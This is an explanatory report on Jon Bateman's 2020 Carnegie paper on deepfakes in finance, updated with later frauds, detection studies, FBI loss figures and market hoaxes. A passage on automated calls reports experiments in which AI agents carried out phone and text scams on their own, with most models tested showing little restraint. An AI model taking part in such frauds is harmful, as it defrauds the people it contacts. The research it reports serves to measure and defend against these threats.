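# Jon Bateman's Carnegie analysis of deepfake threats to the financial system

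## The paper, the disagreement behind it and how it reasons

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, by Jon Bateman, examines how criminals and other hostile actors could use AI-made video, audio, images and text to cause financial harm. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published it in July 2020 as number 7 in its working paper series "Cybersecurity and the Financial System". Bateman sets out ten scenarios, from the theft of one person's identity to a forged recording of central bankers, and compares each with how criminals already did the same thing without AI.

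Bateman's background was in security rather than banking. Before joining Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative, he was an intelligence analyst, policy adviser and speechwriter in the US Defense Department, and then special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Carnegie already had one project on protecting finance from cyberattack and another on keeping deepfakes out of elections, and the paper combines the two subjects. Most public worry about deepfakes at the time concerned elections, and few people had looked closely at the threat to finance.

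In February 2020 Carnegie held a private roundtable at which more than thirty experts from finance, the technology industry and regulatory bodies discussed an early draft. Bateman drew on their comments but does not claim to report a consensus, and he says experts disagreed sharply. Because the meeting was private, outsiders cannot check who held which view.

### Terms

The word "deepfake" comes from deep learning, the AI method behind the forgeries. A developer feeds samples of someone's face or voice to a neural network, a computing system loosely modelled on the brain. The network finds mathematical patterns in the samples and can then generate new footage or speech that fits them. Some of the best-known deepfakes use a refinement that Hwang (2020) describes in *Deepfakes*, a primer for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. One network produces forgeries and a second tries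 to tell them from real samples. The two train against each other until people also have trouble spotting the fakes.

Bateman uses "synthetic media" for all AI-generated video, images, sound and text. He reserves "deepfake" for AI-generated video and audio, usually of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The two main types are face-swap video, which puts one person's facial movements onto another's features, and voice cloning, which copies a person's vocal patterns so that someone else can choose the words.

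Other writers define deepfakes differently. Ferraro, Chipman and Preston (2020), in *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes*, count photographs and text as deepfakes. Schiffrin and Marwick, in a more recent brief on financial fraud for the research institute Data & Society, include still images. Two totals for "deepfake fraud" may therefore cover different kinds of media.

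A cheapfake is deceptive media made without AI, which Bateman also calls manipulated media. It can be a slowed-down video, a forged document or a real photograph with a false caption. Hwang cites a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that circulated as a picture of the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born four years later. Cheapfakes can also be very profitable. Ferraro and colleagues describe how Israeli fraudsters took about $9 million from a businessman by building a replica of the French foreign minister's office, disguising one of themselves as the minister and calling on Skype.

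Bateman adds two terms of his own for how synthetic media reach their audience. Narrowcast media target one person or a few and arrive privately, for instance in a phone call to a payroll officer. Broadcast media target a mass audience, such as investors in general, and spread publicly. The difference matters for defence because a social media platform or newsroom can check a public video before or while it spreads, whereas phone lines, text messages and email go largely unmonitored. Policymakers had nonetheless focused mostly on broadcast media, because of elections.

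### The disagreement in 2020

One group of experts, some of them in the financial industry, ranked deepfakes among the most serious technology problems they faced. They expected deepfakes to weaken trust across the financial system and wanted firms and regulators to act immediately.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that banks, exchanges and brokerages depend on truthful information and often take a familiar voice as proof of identity. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, employee or supplier to make a firm send a payment. Firms had learned to guard against this by telephoning the supposed sender. Ferraro and colleagues, lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, warned that realistic fake video weakens that safeguard. A cloned voice clearly weakens it too.

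Companies had reportedly already lost money to callers using cloned voices. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 after a call from someone he took to be his German boss. That July the security company Symantec said three firms had each lost millions to such calls.

Credit analysts worried about reputation as well as theft. In August 2019 Leroy Terrelonge and Jim Hempstead of the rating agency Moody's warned that deepfakes could threaten companies' financial health. Terrelonge imagined a realistic video of a chief executive making racist comments or boasting of corruption. Constella Intelligence's *The Emerging Threat of Deepfakes to Brands and Executives* quotes him as saying that disinformation attacks could be "a severe credit negative" for the victims. King & Spalding's *Deepfakes, Artificial Intelligence, and Corporate Espionage* (2019), an alert for corporate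 clients, repeated a forecast by the credit-reporting company Experian that deepfakes would disrupt financial markets in 2020.

The case for urgency also rested on lead times. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2020) argued that policymakers had a narrowing window to limit the damage from deepfakes generally. Bateman grants that the same is true in finance, where new defences and partnerships might take years to produce results, so a firm that waits for good data may start too late.

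The evidence was weaker than the public warnings suggested. Ferraro and colleagues open with an estimate that disinformation costs firms $78 billion a year, but that figure covers all disinformation, nearly all of it made without AI. Researchers whose report Fortune (2019) covered found that nobody had offered concrete evidence that the audio in the voice frauds was synthetic. Several of the warnings also came from businesses that sold remedies, either legal advice or, in Constella's case, detection software.

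The opposing group thought deepfakes were overhyped and expected existing systems of trust and authentication to adapt. Its fullest public arguments came from people who studied political propaganda. Hwang, a former Google policy lead, argued that a high-quality deepfake required training data, technical skill and specialised processors at several thousand dollars each (one recent research team had used eight), while a misleading caption costs nothing and often works just as well. He also argued that audiences would grow more suspicious as they heard more about deepfakes, and that detection was improving. He concluded that the threat was real but narrower than usually portrayed, and that focusing on it might distract from deeper problems of disinformation. Keir Giles, a British specialist on Russia, went further and called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", a verdict that Stanford CIS's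 *All's Clear for Deepfakes* quotes to dispute it.

Bateman also argues on the sceptics' behalf that most financial institutions have a long list of unmet technology needs, such as more secure networks, and that these gaps already cause losses they can measure. Money for deepfake defence would have to come from the same budget, though the harm from deepfakes was still mostly speculative.

However, Hwang did not expect the cost barrier to last, because a trained model is a small piece of software that is easy to copy and build into an app. Detectors also often fail on material unlike the examples they learned from. In a second assessment, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in the same month as Bateman's paper, Hwang judged that detection could keep crude fakes "largely at bay" but that tailored ones from skilled actors would become the greater danger.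 His confidence in detection also applies poorly to parts of finance, because it depends on someone being able to inspect the media, and nobody inspects a private phone call asking for a wire transfer.

Both camps accepted that the technology worked. They disagreed about how much it added to the forgery and impersonation that criminals already practised, and about how long defenders could safely wait. Bateman took a position between them. He judged the threat low in 2020 and saw no serious danger to the stability of healthy financial systems, but he thought particular people, firms and fragile economies could suffer real harm. He therefore favoured starting with modest measures and watching closely how the problem developed.

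### The method

Bateman has too few documented cases to measure the threat, so he reasons from scenarios. For each one, he describes how an established crime works, then imagines a version in which AI does part of the job. He compares the two as a criminal might, weighing the effort and skill each demands against the money or disruption it would bring. He then judges how much the AI version adds to the threat. If it is no more dangerous than the crime it replaces, it may need no new response, even if the technology looks alarming.

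Criminals who commit identity theft, for example, already buy stolen personal data in bulk and open credit cards in other people's names. With AI, a thief could clone a supervisor's voice, call an employee and ask for the password to a customer database. The thief would have to plan that call and steer it by keyboard, one victim at a time, while a phishing email can reach a whole company at once. Bateman concludes that cloned voices might supplement the existing trade but would not take it over.

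Synthetic media do not always come out worse in this comparison. Bateman says they can achieve realism that would otherwise take a Hollywood studio, produce output on a scale no human forger could match, and imitate a new style quickly. But he also notes that they are complex and lack a track record in crime.

Bateman included only scenarios that widely available technology made feasible in 2020. He left out those that depended on tools companies still kept to themselves, noting that there might still be time to control their spread. Even so, one seller of voice software said its product could clone a voice convincingly from five minutes of recorded speech and passably from one. To show what anybody could do, Bateman used free web tools to make a mock social media account with a synthetic face, an AI-written biography and an AI-written post. He ran the text generator several times and kept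 the most convincing post, as a criminal would.

This rule keeps far-fetched speculation out of the paper, but it ties the conclusions to the prices and software of 2020. When Bateman judges a scheme unattractive because it is laborious, that judgment holds only while the scheme remains laborious.

Bateman orders the scenarios by the victims' importance to the financial system, starting with individuals and moving up through companies and markets to central banks and regulators. He uses these groups for convenience, since harm can cross between them. Identity theft, for example, harms both the person whose name is on the fraudulent card and the bank that issues it, and many small losses could in theory add up to a large one.

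| Scenario | Target | What is faked | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity theft | Individuals | Voice or face of a wealthy person, or of a corporate officer with access to personal data | Narrowcast |
| 2. Imposter scam | Individuals | Voice or face of a relative or government official | Narrowcast |
| 3. Cyber extortion | Individuals | Pornography of the victim | Narrowcast |
| 4. Payment fraud | Companies | Voice or face of a corporate officer | Narrowcast |
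| 5. Stock manipulation via fabricated events | Companies | Damaging conduct by a corporate leader, or a product endorsement | Broadcast |
| 6. Stock manipulation via bots | Companies | Social media users who attack or praise a brand | Broadcast |
| 7. Malicious bank run | Companies (banks) | Social media users who spread rumours of a bank's weakness | Broadcast |
| 8. Malicious flash crash | Markets | A market-moving event | Broadcast |
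| 9. Fabricated government action | Central banks and regulators | A coming interest rate change, policy shift or enforcement action | Broadcast |
| 10. Regulatory astroturfing | Regulators | Public comments on proposed financial rules | Broadcast |

Deepfake voice phishing, or vishing, is one of three techniques that recur across these scenarios. A caller uses a cloned voice to trick the listener into giving up money or information. It appears in the scenarios on identity theft, imposter scams and payment fraud. The listener recognizes the voice, feels rushed, and blames anything odd on a bad connection.

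Fabricated private remarks are deepfakes in which a public figure seems to say something damaging in private. They could be used to move a share price, start a bank run, crash a market or fake a central bank decision. It is hard to prove that a conversation never took place, so victims have to rely on their reputations, which are sometimes weak.

A synthetic social botnet is a network of fake social media accounts that use AI-generated photographs and posts to pose as independent people. Ordinary bots can be detected because they repeat one another and reuse stolen photographs, but a synthetic account could keep up a consistent personality for months before joining a campaign against a company. Bateman tells financial institutions to give priority to three techniques, including this one, although cyber extortion with synthetic pornography uses none of them.

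### What the method leaves out

Bateman gives no probabilities or forecast of losses, and he does not rank the ten scenarios. He numbers them by the victims' systemic importance, not by likelihood or severity. Readers have to compare ten separate assessments to infer which scenario he found most plausible. At about the same time, a University College London study, cited by the communications consultancy FGS Global, ranked deepfakes first among AI-enabled crimes. But that study compared AI crimes with one another, whereas Bateman asks what AI adds to crimes that people already commit without it.

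Bateman based only one of the paper's ten scenarios on fact, according to *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020), an article he wrote for Techdirt a month after the paper appeared. The other nine were hypothetical when he first conceived them, but he writes that at least two had since come true: blackmailers in India had used synthetic nude photographs, and impostors had reportedly cloned the voice of a Pennsylvania lawyer's son. The second case is weak confirmation. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the lawyer believed that the voice was an AI clone, and he never sent the $9,000 because his real son called in time.

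The loss figures come from the Federal Trade Commission and the FBI, and they count what people and businesses in the United States reported losing to the older crimes in 2019. They show the scale of crimes that deepfakes might be used to commit, but they don't measure the effect of deepfakes themselves. Bateman considers emerging markets more exposed than rich ones. For emerging markets, he cites past rumours about banks and central bankers, but no comparable totals.

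## Would criminals switch to cloned voices and faces?

Bateman's first four scenarios all involve narrowcast media, and in each he asks whether criminals who already make money would bother to change their methods. His answer was mostly no for identity theft, imposter scams and cyber extortion, but he thought the change had already begun in payment fraud.

### The four scenarios

Identity theft was the most common consumer complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. Besides the phone call to obtain a database password, Bateman imagines a thief who clones a rich person's voice and asks an assistant or financial adviser for a wire transfer. He expects cloned voices only to supplement the bulk trade in stolen data. They would be most useful to insiders, who can record a colleague and know what that colleague would ask for.

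Imposter scams ranked second among complaints, and US residents reported losing $667 million to them in 2019. The caller poses as an official, a technical support worker or a relative in trouble and rushes the victim into paying. A cloned voice could make the caller sound like the relative. Bateman also imagined an operation that cloned the voices of all fifty state governors and automatically called victims using the voice of the governor for their area code. But a call from a governor is odd, and scammers already did well by posing as minor officials whose identities are hard to check. He thought impersonating relatives was more promising, though only for scammers willing to research who is related to whom, and he expected it to stay rarer than indiscriminate calling.

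Cyber extortionists usually bluff. They claim to have nude pictures of the victim, and may quote an old leaked password to seem credible. Reported US losses from cyber extortion in 2019 were $107 million, not counting ransomware. With AI, a blackmailer could make fake nude pictures from a single social media photograph. Bateman thought this would work better on each victim, since even people who knew the pictures were fake might pay to keep them from relatives or employers. But he judged a major shift unlikely because bluffing needed almost no skill, while the AI version needed software to collect photographs, generate the fakes and contact the victims.

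Payment fraud involved far more money. US businesses reported losing over $1.7 billion to business email compromise in 2019, nearly half of all cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. The criminal often hacks or imitates the chief executive's email account, and some schemes involve weeks of preparatory calls and messages. A cloned voice could make those calls more convincing, or make the hacked account unnecessary. Bateman expected live face-swaps to make the deception more convincing still, because video calls are often too blurred to show the flaws. Of the four assessments, this is the only one in which he gives no reason for criminals to hold back.

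Bateman's evidence was the 2019 theft of $243,000 from a British energy firm. The executive who sent the money recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice, and the firm's insurer said the callers had probably used commercial software. That made payment fraud the best documented of the four scenarios, but the evidence was thin. Nobody had proved that the voice was synthetic, and he notes that skilled human mimics already committed this kind of fraud.

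### The cost argument

These verdicts share the argument that a deepfake is worth making only if the extra money a criminal expects from each victim justifies the extra time and effort. A criminal who spends an afternoon preparing a call has to target someone who can send a large sum.

Bateman's example of the opposite case is the "grandparent scam", in which fraudsters phone thousands of elderly people, claim to be a grandchild who needs cash, and improvise. Most of the calls fail, so the number of calls matters more than their quality. He wrote that deepfakes would be "neither feasible nor profitable" here. They would suit the smaller group of imposters who study a family first and hope for a bigger payment. Their usefulness also depends on the criminal's own talents. A fluent talker has little need of a clone, but a technically minded criminal could use one instead of paying a skilled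 impersonator or sharing the proceeds.

Bateman assumed that every call would need a person at a keyboard, which ruled out mass scams. Building software that could hold the conversation by itself would have been, in his words, "a complex and novel undertaking".

### Live voices and automated calls

Callers no longer have to type what a cloned voice says. In *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*, Lasa, Alobera and López (2025) describe test attacks in which they spoke live on the phone in a target's voice, after training a model for a few hours on minutes of public recordings. Their employer, NCC Group, says people with limited skill and money could do the same. NCC Group sells simulated attacks of this kind, so it benefits if the threat seems close, but its staff did carry out the attacks described.

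Voice cloning has become very cheap, as Hwang expected in 2020. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make it with a service that cost as little as $5 a month. The call was similar to the scheme Bateman describes with the fifty governors, but it aimed to keep people from voting, and it was a recording that could not answer questions.

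Researchers automated the conversation soon afterwards. Fang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, showed that AI agents could carry out the steps of common phone frauds on their own. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested an automated caller on 240 volunteers who played employees of an invented company. The automated caller got sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those given no warning and 33% of those given the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, far less than a human caller's time would be worth. The volunteers had no real secrets to protect, so real employees might give away less.

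More recent work suggests that even very small frauds could cover the cost of the conversations. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play an online seller who offers free furniture that does not exist and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. Of 1,200 text conversations, 61% ended with a payment, at about 2.5 cents in computing costs for each one. The buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence of how people would behave. The cost is more informative, though it leaves out finding victims, keeping up fake accounts and moving the money. One model refused every time, but five showed little or no restraint, and a criminal can choose which model to use.

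These results undermine Bateman's reason for dismissing mass scams and favour the experts who wanted early action. But they don't show that mass scammers will clone voices, because Figueiredo and colleagues used stock voices and Squire used only text. To imitate a grandchild, a scammer needs a recording of that grandchild and must match it to the right grandparent's telephone number. Neither experiment measured how much work this takes. A scammer could skip it and use a generic young voice on a bad line, much as human callers do now. AI may therefore take over indiscriminate calling with little voice cloning.

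### Whether listeners can tell

The best evidence on how convincing voice clones are comes from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned 220 speakers with commercial software and played recordings to 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely said this about two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply agreeing to everything. A second group heard one clip at a time and judged whether each was real or AI. They identified the clones as AI about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

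Unlike the participants in the test, a victim on the phone hasn't been told that some of the voices are fake, which makes a fake harder to spot. In other respects, the test was harder than a real call. The voices belonged to strangers, and the clips averaged about five seconds. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately.

Knowing the speaker may help less than one would hope. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera et al., 2026) reviewed twelve papers. Many of the accuracy results were between 60% and 80%, but in one experiment, listeners who knew a professor identified a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026) reported a similar 37.5% accuracy for scam scripts, though with just 22 participants and generic voices. A meta-analysis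 cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) puts average accuracy for audio at 62%, with a wide margin because it had only eight estimates.

Bateman assumed that pressure on the victim would help the caller. Gohsen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by giving 30 people a simple memory task while they listened to real and cloned newsreaders. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting the clones, but fear for a relative is a different kind of strain and is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

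This evidence supports the view that a familiar voice is poor proof of identity. It is less directly relevant to whether criminals would switch, because the experiments compare clones with genuine voices. The cost argument depends on how clones compare with human mimics, who have long fooled people over the telephone.

### The large thefts

Payment fraud has developed much as Bateman expected. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues.

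A larger case followed in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. The message asked for urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction by phone. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Molesini had his finance department send €95 million in a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

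Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. China, Portugal and Italy cooperated to recover about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing after passing through a network of accounts into cryptocurrency. The published figures leave about €6 million unexplained. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, but Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe. Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so the public account, including the claim about the cloned voice, depends on anonymous sources.

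The scheme fits Bateman's picture of a skilled criminal who tailors an attack to one victim. It fits less well with the idea that criminals choose between deepfakes and simpler tricks, because these fraudsters used both. Anyone could have sent the opening message, and Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) mentions emails as well. The fraudsters used the clone at the confirmation step, where firms had learned to trust a phone call. Criminals who already run email fraud could add a clone in the same way without giving up their current methods.

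Wealthy people are targets too. Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters mimicked an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, though the money was later recovered.

### Remote identity checks

Bateman gave one sentence to the possibility that criminals would use deepfakes to open bank accounts under false identities and launder money through them. Banks must verify a new customer's identity, a duty known as "know your customer", and many now do this remotely using a photographed document and a short video of the applicant's face. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys seventeen types of attack on AI systems in finance, including deepfakes used against these checks. It classifies methods but doesn't count cases, so it can't show how common such attacks are.

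In a check of this kind, unlike a call to a colleague, nobody at the bank knows the applicant's face. Where software makes the decision, a fraudster who fails may be able to try again with another face with little effort. Bateman doubted that deepfakes would spread in identity theft because each one took so much personal effort, but that reasoning is weaker for these checks.

Something similar happens in hiring. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, a yearly count of complaints about internet crime, describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice. The aim generally appears to be access to the employer's private network. In Bateman's scenario, a criminal seeks the same access by calling an employee for a password, while here the criminal seeks it by getting hired.

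### What the FBI's figures can show

The same report contains the closest thing to a measure of adoption. In 2025 people filed about a million complaints, of which 22,364 mentioned AI. Those complaints involved $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. The table shows the crimes closest to the four scenarios, and investment fraud.

| Type of crime | Reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
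|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including fake relatives in distress | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | $186 million | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
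| Extortion | $122 million | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

At face value, the figures support the sceptics. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. Losses to callers posing as a loved one in distress, the scam most associated with voice cloning in public warnings, were a little over $5 million.

But the figures miss many cases. The FBI applies the AI label only when a complaint refers to AI, so the victim has to suspect it and mention it. A finance officer may find out that the boss never called but never learn how the caller produced the voice. The label can also be too broad. It covers emails written by chatbots as well as deepfakes, victims may be wrong that AI was used, and a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" program would presumably qualify. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise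 how far AI is involved, but the gap would look the same if the remaining scammers used no AI.

Business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI averaged about $224,000 in losses, against $123,000 for the crime as a whole, which supports Bateman's view that deepfakes suit tailored schemes. But there were so few of these complaints that a handful of large ones could explain the difference. Firms that lose more also have more reason to investigate, and so may be more likely to discover that AI was used. A single case can greatly change totals this small. The sum that left Fideuram was more than three times the AI-related losses that American victims of business email compromise reported in all of 2025.

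Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, but none of Bateman's ten scenarios is specifically about it. The closest is a fake celebrity endorsement meant to raise a company's share price. In the frauds the FBI describes, a synthetic video of a celebrity or executive draws people into a supposed investment club, and AI then helps the scammers hold thousands of conversations that each look different to the victim. Bateman expected criminals to choose between a few carefully tailored approaches and many crude ones. In these frauds, software does some of the tailoring, so criminals can tailor their approaches to many victims. But the FBI doesn't separate the videos from the chat messages, and ordinary text may account for much of the total.

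The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its complaints do not yet show a trend. Several more years of complaints would still not settle the main question. Investigators would also have to establish how each caller produced the voice, in both failed and successful attempts, and compare the success and cost of clones with those of ordinary impersonators. If clones did better only where large transfers were at stake, Bateman would be right about who uses them. If they also paid on calls asking for a few hundred dollars, his cost argument would fail. This data will be hard to collect because phone calls are seldom recorded and companies prefer not to discuss their losses. The Fideuram theft became public when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it, seven months after it began.

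## Could fabricated media move markets or start bank runs?

Bateman's other six scenarios involve broadcast media, which work by changing what many investors, depositors or officials believe. The criminal does not have to persuade any particular victim to send money. If he has already bet on a price movement, he only needs other people to trade on the forgery for a few minutes.

### Forged scandals and share prices

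Fraudsters have long spread false claims online to move share prices. In a "pump and dump", they praise a stock they own and sell it when the price rises. In a "short and distort", they bet that a stock will fall and then spread damaging stories about the company. They mostly choose small companies, whose shares are easier to move. In Bateman's fifth scenario, they release a deepfake of a chief executive admitting that the company is insolvent, or of a celebrity endorsing its product.

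Bateman thought fabricated media could be used to manipulate the shares of small companies, which often lack the money and public goodwill to respond quickly. Even if someone soon exposes the fake, the fraudster may already have made a profit. Large companies' shares are harder to manipulate, but he saw a new weakness in their leaders' many interviews and earnings calls, which give a forger plenty of material to copy.

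Bateman considers fabricated private remarks especially damaging. If a forger fakes a public speech, the company can point to the audience and the original footage, but it has no such evidence against a recording of an executive supposedly making sexist comments in private. The forgery could also prompt women to come forward with real complaints of discrimination, which would make it look accurate. Bateman cites experiments in which a substantial minority of people believed a deepfake even though researchers had told them it was fake.

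In November 2026 a very realistic deepfake showed Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, falling for a Chinese spy in a bar. Tjekdet's *AI-videoer med skandaleramt direktør og kinesiske spioner får millioner til at grine* (2026) reports that viewers found it funny and that it raised no fears of misinformation. The scene was absurd, so this is only weak evidence against the possibility that fabricated media could move markets. A fraudster would probably choose something more believable, such as a remark about disappointing sales.

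### Invented crowds

Two of the scenarios fake the opinions of many people at once. In the sixth, a synthetic social botnet attacks or praises a brand to convince investors that customers have changed their minds about it. For example, the accounts might all claim to have caught food poisoning at the same restaurant chain. Some investors use "social sentiment" tools, which measure what people say about companies online. Some also connect these tools directly to trading software, so a botnet could set off trades without any person having read the posts. Bateman expected the danger to grow as more traders linked the two.

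Bateman cites research that linked bursts of ordinary bot activity to small, temporary changes in share prices. Synthetic accounts would be harder to catch than ordinary bots because they write better, but platforms can also detect bots by their behavior and connections. Bateman predicts that the advantage will keep shifting between bot operators and platforms. He also notes that platforms have reasons to avoid large purges, which make user growth look weaker and annoy prominent users who lose followers.

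According to a summary by the research firm NSI (2021), Bateman told a panel in April 2021 that AI-written text was a growing threat and that attacks on companies' brands were a likely way to influence share prices. He expected the cost of deepfakes to limit them to well-financed actors in the short term. Cloned voices and automated conversations are now cheap enough that this limit has largely gone.

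The tenth scenario is astroturfing, in which a covert campaign makes a position seem to have wide public support. US agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and lobbyists and activists had already submitted huge numbers of comments in the names of people who were dead, invented or unaware that their names were being used. Many of these were easy to spot because they were identical or had a few words swapped by software, but AI could write each one differently.

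Bateman's best evidence is a 2019 experiment by a Harvard student, who trained a text generator on old public comments and used it to write 1,001 new ones about a real proposed rule. He submitted them to the government agency responsible, whose system accepted them all. Until he withdrew them, they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the agency had received. People who reviewed a mixture of real and synthetic comments could not tell them apart. The student called himself a "novice coder", used an ordinary laptop and spent less than $100. A US Senate report from the same year found that none of the fourteen agencies surveyed used technology to check that commenters were human.

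Bateman called this form of astroturfing a powerful new method but considered its effect on policy debatable, because agencies pay much more attention to well-known businesses and organisations than to individuals. The experiment showed that fake comments could get in and pass as real, but it did not test whether they could change a rule. His more modest concern was that astroturfing weakens public confidence in how agencies make rules and could lead to legal or political trouble.

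### Market-wide hoaxes

Bateman's eighth scenario, a malicious flash crash, has a real precedent. On 23 April 2013, a state-sponsored group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Automated trading programs did much of the selling that followed. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, lost $136 billion in value in three minutes and fully recovered in the next three.

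A deepfake might have a longer effect than a false report of an explosion at the White House, which journalists can check within minutes. Bateman imagines a recording of the Saudi and Russian oil ministers haggling over production. He also imagines a fake "leak" of the phone call that led to Trump's first impeachment, identical to the published transcript except for a few incriminating additions. Journalists might need hours or days to disprove an altered call. The forger also wouldn't have to hack a news agency, because social media users and reporters might spread the recording.

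However, Bateman thought few people could make such a forgery, because inventing a scene that fooled informed observers and moved a whole market would take great political sophistication as well as technical skill. He also noted that the United States had seen nothing similar in the seven years since 2013, that high-frequency trading had declined, and that traders had become warier of breaking news.

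In the ninth scenario, the forgery shows central bankers or regulators planning a move that would affect prices, such as raising interest rates. Rumours alone had already moved markets. In 2000, US shares slid for several hours on a false story that the chair of the Federal Reserve had been in a car accident. In 2010, a false claim that China's central bank governor had defected briefly unsettled short-term lending markets. Bateman expected forgeries to do most harm where people distrust the authorities and would not believe a denial. He warned that even in stable economies, a slow or confusing official response would give the forger more time to profit.

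In May 2023, after Bateman's analysis appeared, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%. The Los Angeles Times article *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) calls this possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market. The fall was small and brief, but the forgery was a single picture that took far less skill than Bateman thought a market-moving deepfake would need.

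The second hoax was much larger and involved no deepfake. On 7 April 2025, with share prices falling over Trump's new tariffs, a Fox News interviewer asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) describes how accounts on X turned his noncommittal answer into a report that Trump was considering one. According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, analysts discussed it live on the business channel CNBC, and Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC.

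Between 10:08 and 10:18 that morning, the value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion. Roberts (2025) reports in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* that the S&P 500 rose more than 7%. The White House then denied the story. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that shares had lost over $2.2 trillion of the gains by 10:40 and that the index ended the day down only about 0.2%.

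In dollars, the swing was nearly eighteen times the loss in 2013, though shares were also worth much more by 2025. Investors were anxious about tariffs and badly wanted news of a pause, and the quality of the deception had little to do with the difference. This supports Bateman's view that false media are most powerful when they build on a story people already believe or fear, and that a cheapfake can be enough. It counts against his confidence that market professionals had become more careful, since two major news organisations passed on the claim. No well-documented deepfake case from 2026 seems to have had a comparable effect.

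### Bank runs

In the seventh scenario, a botnet spreads rumours that a bank is failing, or a deepfake shows one of its executives admitting it is short of cash. Bateman did not think social media were a main cause of bank runs. Online rumours usually arise from real problems, although they sometimes exaggerate them. After runs on several Bulgarian banks in 2014, the government blamed a "criminal attack" on their reputations, but some of the messages and leaks involved were factual. He therefore expected a deepfake to succeed only when a country's banks were already in trouble. Even then, an attacker might prefer something simpler, such as an old photograph of a queue outside a foreign bank, captioned as if taken locally that day.

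Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers, frightened by real losses on its bonds rather than by a forgery, withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. Some warned one another on social media, but customers also talked privately, so the speed of the run is not evidence of how much social media contributed. The run shows how little time a bank may have to answer a false story when people can move money by phone.

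A British study from February 2025 tried to measure how people would react to such a story. Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, used AI to create false headlines and social media posts saying that customers' money was not safe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 UK residents. After seeing the material, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to. About 80% said they were likely to share it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

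The study estimates that £10 of social media advertising could shift as much as £1 million in deposits. Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) explains that the researchers calculated this from average deposits, advertising prices and estimates of how many people would see the adverts, without observing any withdrawals. They also projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to act. If each advert reaches one person, that is about 40%, more than the share who said they were extremely likely to move their money. The projection therefore assumes that everyone in that group would move their money, along with some people who were less certain.

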